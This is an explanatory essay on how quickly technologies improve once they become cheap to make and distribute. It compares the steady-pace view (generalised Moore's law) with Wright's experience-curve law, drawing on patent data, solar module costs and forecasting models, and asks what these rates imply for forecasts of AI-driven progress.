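# How fast technologies improve once they are cheap to make and distribute, and what this implies for advanced AI

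## The question and the measures of improvement

Most technologies keep improving after they become cheap to make and distribute. Batteries store more energy per dollar, cameras take sharper pictures, and programs run faster. Rates of improvement range from about 2% a year to more than 100%, and researchers disagree about what determines them. Some think each technology improves at its own steady annual rate. Others think the rate depends on how much of the product people make, or that improvement slows once a product is cheap and its makers have settled on a standard design. Some also think that products people can copy almost for free, such as software, improve faster than the rest.

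A battery for the home gives the question a concrete form. Suppose that a factory can make a battery that stores 5 kilowatt-hours of electricity, that the battery sells for $1,000, and that a lorry can bring it to any house. How many years pass before $1,000 buys 50 kilowatt-hours? (The battery is imaginary, and so are its figures here and below.)

The question matters for forecasting the effects of advanced AI, meaning AI able to do nearly all the research and engineering work that people now do. Such an AI might discover a new kind of battery very quickly, but the first version would probably still be poor, and the AI would have to turn it into a good one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. Forethought, which published the paper, shortens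 the decade to "just a few years" in the summary on its *Our research* web page. Taken literally, a century in a decade means that everything happens ten times as fast, so a gain that once took 23 years would take a little over two. However, discovery might speed up that much while the improvement of physical products speeds up less. A forecaster can therefore start with past rates of improvement as a base rate, and then has to argue for how far AI would move it.

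### Becoming cheap, getting better and spreading

A successful product becomes cheap enough for ordinary buyers, improves, and spreads among the people who could use it. Forecasts often confuse these three developments. Suppose engineers build the first working battery of a new kind in 2000. In 2020 it begins to sell in volume at a price that ordinary households pay, which makes 2020 its mass-market year. By 2035 most households own one, and in 2043 a dollar buys ten times as much storage as it did in 2020. Depending on what is measured, the battery took 20, 15, 23 or 43 years. The question about improvement concerns only the 23 years from 2020 to 2043.

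The wait before the mass-market year depends on things like finding materials that work, raising money and building the first factories. Adoption, the spread of a product among its potential users, depends partly on factors that have little to do with quality. A household that bought a rival battery last year may not need another for ten years, however good the new one is. A product can also spread for decades with little change, or improve a lot while only a few specialists buy it.

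Researchers measure these developments separately. *Forecasting Technological Progress*, Lafond's review of a decade of statistical work, lists performance curves, experience curves and diffusion curves as separate keywords. A performance curve plots a technology's performance by calendar year. An experience curve plots the cost of a unit against the number of units produced so far. A diffusion curve plots the share of possible users who have adopted the product, so a steep one is not evidence that the product is getting better.

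Improvement and adoption overlap in time, and each affects the other. Growing sales give makers money and practice, and people who had held back start buying when the battery gets better. A forecaster who added the 15 years of adoption to the 23 years of improvement would count the years from 2020 to 2035 twice.

### Cheap to make and cheap to distribute

A technology is cheap to make when producing one more unit costs little, and cheap to distribute when getting that unit to its user costs little. These two costs can differ widely. Bricks, for example, are cheap to make but so heavy that carrying them a long way can cost more than making them.

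Modern factories make cars that many households can afford, but each car still requires steel, labour, space on a ship or lorry, and a dealer to sell it. Nearly all the cost of a computer program is in writing it, which may take hundreds of programmers years. Each further copy costs almost nothing, and the internet can deliver it to a million users in a day. A program that costs $10 million to write costs $10 million per user if it has one user and $1 per user if it has ten million.

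This difference affects how a better version reaches people. A carmaker with a better engine has to refit a production line, and owners benefit only when they replace their cars. If people keep their cars for 15 years and buy them at a steady rate, the average car on the road is seven or eight years behind the newest. A software company can update every connected machine overnight. "Ten times better" could therefore describe either the best car on sale or the average car on the road, but for a program that updates itself, the newest version and the average version in use are nearly the same. The measures that follow describe the newest product on sale.

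### The measures

The basic measure is the improvement rate, k, which is the yearly exponential growth rate of a technology's performance, or of its performance per unit of cost. If Q0 is the performance at the start and Q(t) the performance t years later, then

Q(t) = Q0 exp(kt)

where exp(kt) is the number 2.718 raised to the power kt. The growth compounds, so that every year multiplies performance by the same factor. With k = 0.10, the storage that $1,000 buys rises from 5 kilowatt-hours to about 5.5 after one year and 13.6 after ten. To find k from two observations, one takes the natural logarithm of their ratio and divides it by the number of years between them. A battery that goes from 5 to 10 kilowatt-hours in seven years has k = 0.69/7, or about 0.10.

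A technology's doubling time, the number of years it takes to become twice as good, is 0.69 divided by k. The time it takes to become ten times as good is 2.30 divided by k, because 2.30 is the natural logarithm of ten.

| Improvement rate (k) | Gain after one year | Doubling time | Time to become ten times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 35 years | 115 years |
| 0.05 | 5% | 14 years | 46 years |
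| 0.10 | 11% | 6.9 years | 23 years |
| 0.30 | 35% | 2.3 years | 7.7 years |
| 1.00 | 172% | 8 months | 2.3 years |

At the slow end of the range, a tenfold improvement in batteries would take longer than the buyer of the first battery would live. At the fast end, it would take little more than two years. A rate of 100% (k = 1.00) multiplies performance by 2.7 in a year, rather than doubling it, because the improvement also compounds within the year. The formula also treats k as constant, but whether this is true of real technologies is disputed.

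Performance per dollar can rise because a product gets better or because it gets cheaper, and the two rates add. If the storage in each battery grows at 4% a year while its price falls at 6%, then k is 0.10. If the price stays constant and the storage grows at 10%, k is also 0.10. Performance per dollar can therefore keep improving while the price stays the same. For example, if $1,000 buys a battery that holds 5 kilowatt-hours in one year and one that holds 10 seven years later, performance per dollar has doubled.

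A quality-adjusted price shows such gains by correcting for changes in what the product does. The battery still costs $1,000, but the price of a kilowatt-hour of storage has fallen from $200 to $100. For lighting, the equivalent is the price of an hour of light rather than of a lamp. Computing has a similar but inverse measure, speed per dollar. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes from 2015, charts its growth in millions of instructions per second per dollar.

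Every measure of this kind leaves something out. Storage per dollar doesn't include a battery's weight, its fire risk or how many times it can be recharged. A new battery may store ten times as much energy per dollar as an older one but only twice as much per kilogram, so a comparison of k between technologies depends on which qualities the researchers chose to measure.

Experience and the learning rate measure progress against production instead of time. Experience is the total number of units of a product made so far. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time experience doubles. With a learning rate of 20%, a battery that costs $1,000 after makers have built 10,000 will cost $800 after 20,000 and $640 after 40,000. Wright's law is the claim that costs follow this pattern.

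To convert a learning rate into a yearly rate of improvement, one has to know how fast experience grows. If the battery's quality stays the same and experience doubles every two years, a learning rate of 20% gives k of about 0.11. If experience doubles only every ten years, k is about 0.02. At that learning rate, a tenfold fall in cost takes a little more than ten doublings, by which point makers have built about 1,300 times as many batteries in total as they had at the start. That would take about 21 years if experience doubles every two years, and about a century if it doubles every ten.

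### Where the question comes from

People who study AI strategy have asked related questions since at least 2012, when Luke Muehlhauser compiled a long list of strategic questions about AI in *AI risk & opportunity*, including how to foresee and guide technological development. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how quickly a human-level machine might become radically more intelligent. He expressed the rate of change in intelligence as "optimization power", the effort going into making the system smarter, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making it smarter. He thought the change would more likely take minutes to years than decades or centuries.

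*Superintelligence 6* (2014), the notes for one session of an online reading group on the book, applies this way of thinking to ordinary technologies. It proposes investigating how much investment rises in technologies that look promising, how much the money affects their progress, and what would limit technological progress if human thought became much faster. It tries a first case, renewable energy, where government funding in developed countries had risen steeply in the early 1980s. The charts of technical progress bore little relation to the funding, and some were "shockingly straight". This was a quick look at charts from one field, and research money may take many years to show up in products. If the pattern were general, though, it would weaken the expectation that an AI could speed up a technology simply by putting more effort into it.

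The following week's notes, *Superintelligence 7*, covered competition between projects. Katja Grace (2014) suggested measuring the gaps in development time between modern software projects and finding out what causes them. In a guest contribution, Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread worldwide because they are more useful the more widely people deploy them, so a small group of inventors will usually sell or lease what it has. He reckoned that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. If a first version is crude and takes years to improve, rivals have those years to catch up.

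In January 2015 AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI is likely to develop, held a workshop on futures in which no single AI project dominates. The workshop led to AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects*. The first project on the list is to assume that AI software is like other software and work out what present-day software development would imply about whether progress in performance is "smooth or jumpy", how far ahead the leading team tends to be, and how often the lead changes hands. AI Impacts also refers readers to Muehlhauser's list of "superintelligence strategy" questions. A companion list, AI Impacts' *Possible Empirical Investigations*, suggests estimating how long past technological projects with clear long-term goals took to reach them, and separating the contributions of hardware and software to progress in chess programs and in solvers for logic puzzles.

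The projects from AI Impacts and the reading group come close to the question of the tenfold battery, but none of them measures improvement from the year when a product became cheap. There also seems to be no published study that identifies when each of a range of products reached the mass market and measures their improvement from then on. The evidence therefore has to come from research done for other purposes. The works that Lafond cites include cost forecasts for the energy transition, a study of whether demand in the Second World War drove costs down, and estimates of improvement rates from patent data.

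Most studies of improvement cover a technology's whole record, including the years when it was rare and expensive, and this can mislead. Suppose that the battery improved at k = 0.20 during the 20 years before its mass-market year and at k = 0.05 during the 20 years after. A study of all 40 years would find an average of 0.125, which implies a tenfold gain in about 18 years. But at the later pace, a tenfold gain would take 46 years. For a product that improved faster once it was cheap, the average would understate the later pace. Only a rate measured from the mass-market year onwards is direct evidence of how fast a technology improves once it is cheap. We can infer that pace from a whole-record rate only to the extent that the pace stayed the same when the product became cheap.

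## The view that each technology improves at its own steady pace

According to the generalised Moore's law, each technology improves exponentially with time, at its own roughly constant rate, whatever the product costs and however many people buy it. If home batteries improved at k = 0.10 when only a few laboratories owned them, they would still improve at 0.10 with ten million in use. If the law holds, forecasters can rely on the rate measured over a technology's whole record even after the product becomes cheap.

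### From computer chips to other technologies

Gordon Moore wrote in 1965 about the growing number of transistors, or electronic switches, on a chip. In its familiar form, Moore's law is that this number doubles every two years, which gives a k of about 0.35, or growth of 41% a year. Other computer hardware also improved exponentially. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives the example of hard drives, which did so even though their performance depends on physical factors unrelated to transistor density.

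Christopher Magee, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began measuring the pace of other technologies in 2003. Many of them, he told MIT News, "weren't going as fast as Moore's Law". Heebyung Koh and Magee tracked progress in a function, such as storing energy, rather than in a particular device. They started with information technology, and *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) extended the method to energy. Improvement in a single design may slow as it reaches its limits, but the function can keep improving if another design replaces it.

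### The measured rates

*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) compares 28 technological domains. A domain is a set of products that do the same job by the same scientific principles, so batteries and flywheels belong to different domains although both store energy. The data cover 71 measures of performance, most of them per dollar or per unit of some other constraint, such as volume. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017) reports that the choice of constraint makes little difference to the yearly rate of improvement. Speaking of a technology's own pace would make little sense if performance per dollar and performance per litre grew at very different rates.

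The rates of improvement range from 3.1% a year for electric motors to 65% for optical fibre communication. A tenfold improvement takes 74 years at the first rate and three and a half at the second. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (Benson and Magee, 2018) calls such rates "roughly time independent".

Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, explain that the group kept only record-breaking data points, meaning observations that beat every earlier one. For example, if the best known battery stored 100 watt-hours per kilogram in 1980, and new ones stored 90 in 1983 and 120 in 1986, the group would drop the 1983 figure. The researchers then plotted the logarithm of performance against the year and took the slope of the best straight line as k. The lines fit well, accounting for between 73% and 99% of the variation,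 depending on the domain. However, a series made up only of records can never fall, which makes a good fit easier to get.

Where a series was long enough, the group used only the data points after 1976, when its patent data begin. Some of the rates are therefore closer to direct evidence of how fast cheap products improve. For example, the record for combustion engines runs from 1896 to 2002, and households had been buying cars for decades by 1976. The measured rate for engines is a 5.7% yearly increase in power per kilogram.

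A straight line on such a chart doesn't prove that time drives improvement. If sales of a product grow by the same percentage every year, its performance will follow a smooth curve whether it is plotted against time or against the number sold, so we can't tell from the chart alone which of the two matters. Cases in which effort grew less regularly are more informative. In the working paper that preceded the 2016 article, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) looked for such cases, using the number of patents as one measure of effort. In some domains, performance grew exponentially even though the number of patents did not. Performance showed a high-quality fit with time in all 28 domains, but with patents in fewer than half.

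This is probably the best argument for the steady-pace view, since it separates the effect of time from that of at least one kind of effort. But patents are a poor substitute for sales, because a product can sell in huge numbers with few patents behind it. Magee and colleagues also thought that the rival account, experience curves, may suit a single design made in one factory, while Moore's law better describes long-run change across many designs.

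### A forecast with a margin of error

A constant average pace still allows good and bad years. Farmer and Lafond built this into the law by treating the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of cost changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

Here μ is the drift, which is negative when cost is falling. If the quality of the product stays the same, k is −μ. The shocks average zero and have a typical size (standard deviation) of s. In this model the effect of each shock is permanent. If a silicon shortage raises the price of solar panels by 20%, the next year's fall starts from the higher price. Older studies instead fitted a fixed trend line, to which costs return after every disturbance.

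To forecast the cost τ years ahead, one adds μ to the logarithm of the latest cost τ times. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, and the forecaster has estimated μ from only m past yearly changes, so any mistake in it repeats every year. Together they give

typical error = s √(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term under the square root comes from the shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from uncertainty about the drift. The error grows roughly with the square root of time over short horizons and almost in proportion to time over long ones.

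Farmer and Lafond applied the model to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. The 33 yearly changes up to then gave μ = −0.10 and s = 0.15. For 2023, ten years ahead, the central forecast is $0.82 × exp(−1.0), or $0.30. The formula gives a typical error of 0.15 × √(10 + 100/33), or 0.54, on the logarithmic scale. Forecasts for other technologies had larger errors than this formula predicts, because part of one year's shock tends to carry over into the next. Farmer and Lafond's correction for this carry-over raises the error to 0.73. The 95% range extends two such errors in either direction, which multiplies or divides the forecast by about 4.3 and gives a range of $0.07 to $1.29.

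| Year forecast from 2013 | Central forecast per watt | Typical error (logarithmic) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | 0.15 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | 0.47 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | 0.73 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | 1.03 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

On these figures, there was about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Even if the law holds, and with more than three decades of data, the top of the ten-year range is 18 times the bottom. A forecast for a product with a short record would be even less precise. Technologies that improve quickly also tend to have larger shocks, and Farmer and Lafond know of no prior reason to expect this.

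Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies. From each possible date in the past, they used the previous five yearly changes to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with the horizon much as the corrected formula predicts. When they based each forecast on more history, going from 4 yearly changes to 16, the errors shrank. If technologies often changed pace, the older data should have made the forecasts worse. This is good evidence that rates are stable over a decade or two. The evidence is weaker for longer periods, because few of the records were long enough to test, and at horizons beyond 11 years progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Progress in computing may even have sped up over the long run, in which case Moore's law would be a fair approximation only for spans of about 50 years or less.

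Some of the 53 products were cheap all along. The cost of milk in the United States fell by about 2% a year over 79 years, Japanese beer by 3% and black-and-white televisions by 7%. These rates are more useful for forecasting cheap products than the transistor's 50%. But Farmer and Lafond did not correct them for quality, and televisions were much better at the end of the record than at the start, so their k was higher than 7%. These records also don't show whether the pace changed when a product first became cheap, which would take data from before and after its mass-market year.

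### Predicting the pace from patents

Most technologies have no long record of performance, so Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Magee (2021) used patents to predict a rate of improvement for nearly every technology in the US patent system. MIT News reports their main results in *A comprehensive study of technological change*.

They began by sorting patents into domains. Every US patent carries codes from both an American and an international classification, and patents that share a particular pair of codes usually concern the same technology. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) gives the example of milling machines, which are where American class 409 overlaps with international class B23C. Singh and colleagues extended this approach to 1,757 domains containing 97% of US patents.

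The next step was to work out how central each domain's patents are. Each patent lists the earlier patents it builds on, and these citations link millions of inventions into a network. A patent is central if many chains of citations pass through it. In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) tested several patent measures and found that the most reliable predictor of a domain's rate of improvement was the centrality of the patents its inventors cite, rather than the centrality of their own patents.

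Older patents have had more time to gather citations, so the raw scores need correcting. The researchers compared the real network with 1,000 randomised versions of it, then ranked each patent against others filed in the same year. This gives each patent a score between 0 and 1, and the domain average is 0.27 for milling machines and 0.78 for electronic computation.

A regression then turns the scores into rates. Triulzi and colleagues fitted it to 30 domains whose rates were already known (the original 28 plus permanent magnets and hybrid maize). The predicted rate doubles with each increase of about 0.11 in average centrality, and centrality accounts for 64% of the variance in the measured rates. This let Singh and colleagues predict a rate for each of the 1,757 domains from its patents alone.

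The predicted rates range from 2% a year, for mechanical treatments that remove hair and wrinkles, to 216%, for systems that exchange information dynamically over several channels. More than 80% of the domains are predicted to improve at less than 25% a year, so a tenfold gain in any of them would take more than nine years. At 216% it would take 13 months. The domains predicted to improve faster than computer chips, which improve by 42% a year under Moore's law, are mostly software and algorithms.

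The number of patents in a domain is a poor predictor of how quickly it improves. Benson and Magee measured 28 domains, which had between 154 and 149,491 patents each, and found a correlation of 0.33 between the number of patents and the improvement rate, k (p = 0.085). Industrial 3D printing, with a few hundred patents, improved about as fast as integrated circuits. This is consistent with the view that pace depends on the technology and not on how much work people put into it. But with only 28 domains, a moderate effect of effort could also produce a correlation of 0.33, so the result doesn't show that extra research makes no difference.

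### Doubts about the data

All the predictions for the 1,757 domains depend on the 30 measured ones, whose patents make up less than 15% of the US total. Those 30 domains have only 398 observations between them, or about 13 each. In nine of the 30, the regression's estimate is off by more than a factor of two, even though Triulzi and Magee fitted it to those measured rates. The table shows examples of estimates within and outside that range.

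| Domain | Measure of performance | Measured k | k estimated from patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical communication | Data rate times distance, per dollar | 0.651 | 0.375 |
| Integrated-circuit processors | Transistors per chip | 0.363 | 0.436 |
| Electronic computation | Computations per second | 0.330 | 1.020 |
| Genome sequencing | Base pairs read per dollar | 0.293 | 0.124 |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 0.095 | 0.161 |
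| Batteries | Watt-hours per kilogram | 0.070 | 0.121 |
| Hybrid maize | Bushels per acre | 0.012 | 0.048 |

The most worrying error is for electronic computation, whose rate of improvement the regression overestimates by a factor of three. It has the highest centrality of the 30 measured domains, so it is the closest to the software domains at the top of the distribution. No measured technology improved at more than 65% a year, so every prediction above that is an extrapolation. Singh told MIT News that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured performance in software and clinical medicine over long periods, so no direct measurement supports the claim that some software improves at 200% a year. The finding that most technologies improve slowly is safer because it falls within the range of measured rates and agrees with them, since half of the 30 domains improved at less than 15% a year.

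Magee's group has tried to address the concern about selection. Triulzi and colleagues chose their predictor by repeatedly fitting the regression to a random half of the 30 domains and checking it against the other half. Benson and Magee had run a similar test on an earlier predictor, the number of citations that patents receive in their first three years. Its correlation with k was 0.76 across all 28 domains. They then split the domains at random into two groups of 14 ten times, and the correlation varied little from group to group. So the pattern doesn't come from a few unusual technologies. But Benson and Magee concede that the concern about selection "cannot be fully answered", and because the 28 domains are mostly physical technologies, splitting them at random can't show how software behaves.

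The available records may also be biased towards technologies that improve, because people are more likely to keep decades of data on them. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data were available, and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. The 13 included nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13% a year, as well as crude oil, petrol and cane sugar.

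Farmer and Lafond reply that they set out to study technologies that are improving, and that their basic results held when they removed various parts of the data. The exclusions do have only a small effect on the typical rate. Their published estimates give a median fall in cost of about 7% a year for the 53 technologies they kept, and restoring the other 13 lowers it to about 6%. But someone forecasting a new invention's progress doesn't know in advance which group it will join. One in five of the original 66 showed no detectable improvement, and the share might be higher among technologies whose costs nobody recorded.

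Even technologies that improve a great deal may do so in bursts. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) presents 11 data series containing 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, many of which lasted for decades. The group identified the plateaus by eye and chose the series as examples of progress stopping, so the series don't show how common plateaus are. But they do show a weakness in the record-breaker method. A technology sets no records during a plateau, which leaves a gap between data points, and the fitted line runs straight across it. A product could go 15 years without improving and still have a fairly high average rate of improvement in the data.

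Farmer and Lafond accept that trends sometimes break, but argue that the forecast errors they measured already include the breaks in their data, and that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is a fair defence of using the model to set margins of error. It gives less support to the idea that each technology improves at a constant pace, because a margin that already allows for changes of pace can't show that the pace is constant.

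Some evidence suggests that technologies slow with age. Benson and Magee found that domains with newer patents improve faster, with a correlation of 0.54. This could be because newer technologies are faster by nature, which would fit the steady-pace view, or because every technology starts fast and then slows. Solar modules seem to have slowed. By Farmer and Lafond's figures, their inflation-adjusted price fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, and by about 10% a year from 1980 onwards, which implies a fall of about 19% a year before 1980. That early rate is only a rough guide, because it depends on a single price from 1956, when hardly anyone bought solar cells. If it is right, the pace nearly halved while solar power was still a specialist product, so becoming cheap did not cause the slowdown.

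## The view that producing more drives improvement

People who accept Wright's law think that a technology improves as its makers gain experience, so its yearly pace depends on how fast they add to the total number built. Suppose that every factory making home batteries closed for ten years and then reopened. If batteries improve with time, as the generalised Moore's law implies, the first ones made after reopening would reflect ten years of improvement. If Wright's law is right, they would cost about the same as before, because nobody would have gained experience in the meantime.

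### From aircraft to energy forecasts

In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs that plotted the cost of each aeroplane against its place in the production sequence. According to Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, the mass production of cars and the dream of a family aeroplane seem to have inspired his work on costs. On logarithmic scales the curves became straight lines. The labour needed for the Nth airframe was proportional to N^(−1/3), so each doubling of N cut it by about a fifth. By this rule, the eighth plane takes 80% as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth (Hirschmann, *Profit from the Learning Curve*, 1964). According to *Learning by Doing* (2011), the rule later became basic to the RAND Corporation's cost planning for the US Air Force.

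Wright had little data, with fewer than 150 aeroplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in another. His claim was also weaker than the one now named after him. Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Mishina thinks Wright may not have minded whether the horizontal axis showed total output or output per year. Factories built aeroplanes so slowly that a yearly rate would have been hard to measure, so he used the running total instead.

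The economist Kenneth Arrow turned the pattern into a theory of progress. Geanakoplos explains in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics* that economists in the 1950s had found that the accumulation of machines could not account for all the growth in output. They attributed the rest to technological progress, which they modelled as a function of time alone. Arrow opened his 1962 paper by calling such trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance", and complained that they gave policymakers nothing to act on. He concluded from research on learning that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. He measured experience by total investment rather than total output, which fits this conclusion because new equipment brings new problems.

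The early learning curve covered only direct labour. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, developed the broader experience curve after advising a manufacturer that had cut its costs for years and still barely survived. BCG's *The Experience Curve* attributes the firm's difficulty to its larger competitors, whose costs were lower and also falling.

Energy forecasters now use the same idea. Many energy models contain experience curves, which make the future cost of a solar panel depend on how many panels people buy in the model (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018, *Wright meets Markowitz*). In such a model, a government that buys an expensive clean technology today makes it cheaper for later buyers. If cost depended only on the date, early purchases would have no such benefit.

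### How production could lower cost

Wright listed several causes. Workers become more proficient, and fewer changes interrupt them. Machine setup time is spread over more units, and better tooling lets less skilled people do the work. Mishina notes that this list closely matches the one Adam Smith gave in 1776 to explain the productivity of a pin factory. Wright's list mixes the effects of practice, scale and machinery. People who hold this view today add research funded by sales.

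The effect of practice is easiest to see where little else changes. In *Small steps for workers, a giant leap for productivity*, Hendel and Spiegel (2013) studied a steel mill that made the same product with the same main equipment for almost 12 years. Its output doubled, which corresponds to a k of about 0.06. The mill stood idle less often, ran more batches in a given time and got more steel from each batch. Some of the gain came from minor investments and an incentive plan for workers, but Hendel and Spiegel attribute a large part of it to experimenting and tweaking. Gains can be faster when a product is new. The labour per B-17 bomber at Boeing's Seattle plant fell by almost nine-tenths in three years of wartime production.

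Larger plants spread the cost of buildings, equipment and managers over more units. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, assume that the cost of labour, electricity and equipment per solar module is proportional to plant size to the power −0.27. This means these costs are 46% lower per module in a plant ten times as large. The exponent is only a rough guide because it comes from comparing just two plant sizes in a 1997 study.

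High sales also justify buying better machines. A machine that costs $1 million and saves $1 per battery would save only $100,000 in a factory that makes 100,000 batteries over the machine's life, but $10 million in a factory that makes ten million.

Sales can also pay for research, and expected sales give firms a reason to do it. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) cites an argument that costs fall as experience grows because firms that have sold a lot expect to sell more, and so invest more in research. If so, a large expected market could speed up improvement before anyone had much practice making the product.

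These causes would behave differently if sales collapsed. A half-empty factory loses its savings from size at once, but its workers keep their skills for a while and its engineers keep their designs. In most industries, however, yearly output and total output rise together, and Mishina warns that statistics alone can then rarely separate the effects of size and learning. Way and colleagues therefore treat experience as a stand-in for everything that accumulates as people make more of a product.

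### From experience to a yearly rate

If C is the cost of a unit, X is experience, and C0 and X0 are their starting values, Wright's law is

C = C0 (X/X0)^(−b)

The exponent b measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Doubling X multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b), and a learning rate of 20% means that b = 0.32. Now let experience grow exponentially at the rate g, so that X = X0 exp(gt). Substituting this into the first equation gives

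C = C0 exp(−bgt)

Cost therefore falls exponentially at the rate bg, and if the product's quality stays the same, k = bg. This result is called Sahal's identity, after the researcher who pointed it out in 1979. If experience grows by 30% a year, g is the natural logarithm of 1.30, or 0.26, and k is 0.32 × 0.26, or about 0.08.

| Yearly growth of experience | k at a 20% learning rate | Yearly fall in cost | Time to a tenfold fall |
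|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.22 | 20% | 10 years |
| 30% | 0.084 | 8.1% | 27 years |
| 10% | 0.031 | 3.0% | 75 years |
| 5% | 0.016 | 1.6% | 147 years |

Learning rates differ between products, with most between 5% and 40% in a survey that Way and colleagues report. They add that minerals and fossil fuels mostly have learning rates close to zero, because their costs have hardly fallen in the long run despite the enormous quantities extracted.

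If g is constant, k is too, so a record of steady improvement can fit both laws. Lafond and colleagues studied 51 products and found that experience had usually grown exponentially and fairly smoothly, so the two laws forecast about equally well. They tested Wright's law using the true figures for later production. A real forecaster would have to predict those figures too, which adds another source of error.

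Cost also affects sales. A cheaper battery attracts more buyers, whose purchases add to experience and lower the cost again. Suppose that each 1% fall in price raises yearly sales by 1.5%, and that rising incomes would make sales grow at a rate of 0.05 even if the price stood still. If the price follows cost and growth is steady, experience grows at the same rate as sales, so

g = 0.05 + 1.5k

k = 0.32g

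The solution is g = 0.096 and k = 0.031. If buyers had ignored the price, k would have been only 0.016, so the loop nearly doubles the pace of improvement. The effect is larger when buyers respond more strongly. Once a 1% price cut raises sales by a little over 3%, these equations have no steady solution, and growth would accelerate until makers ran short of factories or customers. (The loop also means that a correlation between sales and cost can't by itself show which caused which.)

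The same loop can hold back a new technology. Way and colleagues modelled a choice between an established technology that improves slowly and an expensive new one that improves quickly as more of it is produced. In some cases, the best plan was to spend little on the new technology if demand was below a critical level, because the market was too small to bring its cost down far enough. Once demand was above that level, the best plan switched abruptly to spending most of the money on the new technology. A promising battery could therefore stay expensive because too few people wanted it at its first price.

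Wright's law implies that improvement slows once the market is full. In a hypothetical market, makers have built 10 million home batteries, 2.3 million of them in the past year, and cumulative production has been growing by 30% a year. Every household that wants a battery now has one, so people buy only replacements, at 2.3 million a year. Cumulative production then grows by 23% in the first year, 7% in the eleventh and less than 5% from the seventeenth. Twenty years of flat sales cut the cost by 43%, whereas another twenty years of 30% growth would have cut it by 82%. With flat sales, each further cut of the same percentage takes about twice as long as the one before, as BCG observed of the early learning curve.

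The fastest improvement after the mass-market year should therefore come while the product is still spreading. Improvement may slow later because sales have stopped growing, even if engineers still have ideas. New uses can restart that growth, as they would if households began buying a second battery for the car. The forecast also depends on what counts as the same product. If a new battery chemistry is counted separately, its cumulative production can double many times in a few years, but if its makers benefit from all the batteries built before it, the first million new ones add little to their experience.

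### Solar modules

Solar modules have often been cited in support of this view because their cost has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the capacity produced. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that a typical module cost $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, all in 2015 dollars. That gives a k of 0.10 over those 32 years. By Sahal's identity, a learning rate of 20% would produce this pace if experience grew by about 38% a year.

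To find out what lay behind the fall, Kavlak and colleagues built an engineering model of cost instead of fitting a curve. In simplified form it is

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (watts per module × yield)

Yield is the share of modules that come out without faults. Plant costs are labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment. Several factors improved at once, and their effects multiply. If modules produced twice the power and their inputs cost half as much, the cost per watt would fall to a quarter, and whichever change was counted first would seem to matter more. Kavlak and colleagues avoid this by crediting each factor in proportion to the logarithm of its change. For example, efficiency, the share of sunlight that a module turns into electricity, rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001. The logarithm of the ratio of 13 to 8 is 0.486. Multiplying this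 by an average cost for the period of about $12.30 per watt attributes roughly $6 of the $25 fall to efficiency.

| Cause | Share of fall, 1980–2001 | Share of fall, 2001–2012 | Share of fall, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher module efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon per unit of area | 15% | 8% | 14% |
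| Larger wafers (the slices of silicon in a module) | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger plants | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in plant costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

The shares for the whole period mostly reflect the years when solar power was expensive, because $25 of the $28 fall came before 2001. The later years are more informative about improvement after a product becomes cheap. The typical plant grew from 13 megawatts of modules a year in 2001 to 1,000 in 2012, and plant growth became the largest single cause of the fall in cost. Over the same years k rose to 0.12, from 0.09 in the earlier period. Wright's law would lead one to expect faster improvement during such a large expansion of production.

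Kavlak and colleagues also sorted the causes by type of activity. They credit research and development with 59% of the decline over the whole period, economies of scale with 22%, and learning by doing with 7%. They define learning by doing narrowly, as small improvements from repeating routine production, and attribute only the higher yield to it. Practice may also have helped makers cut larger wafers and waste less silicon. Even so, repetition seems to have been a minor cause, and if production drove the decline, it did so mainly by paying for research and larger factories.

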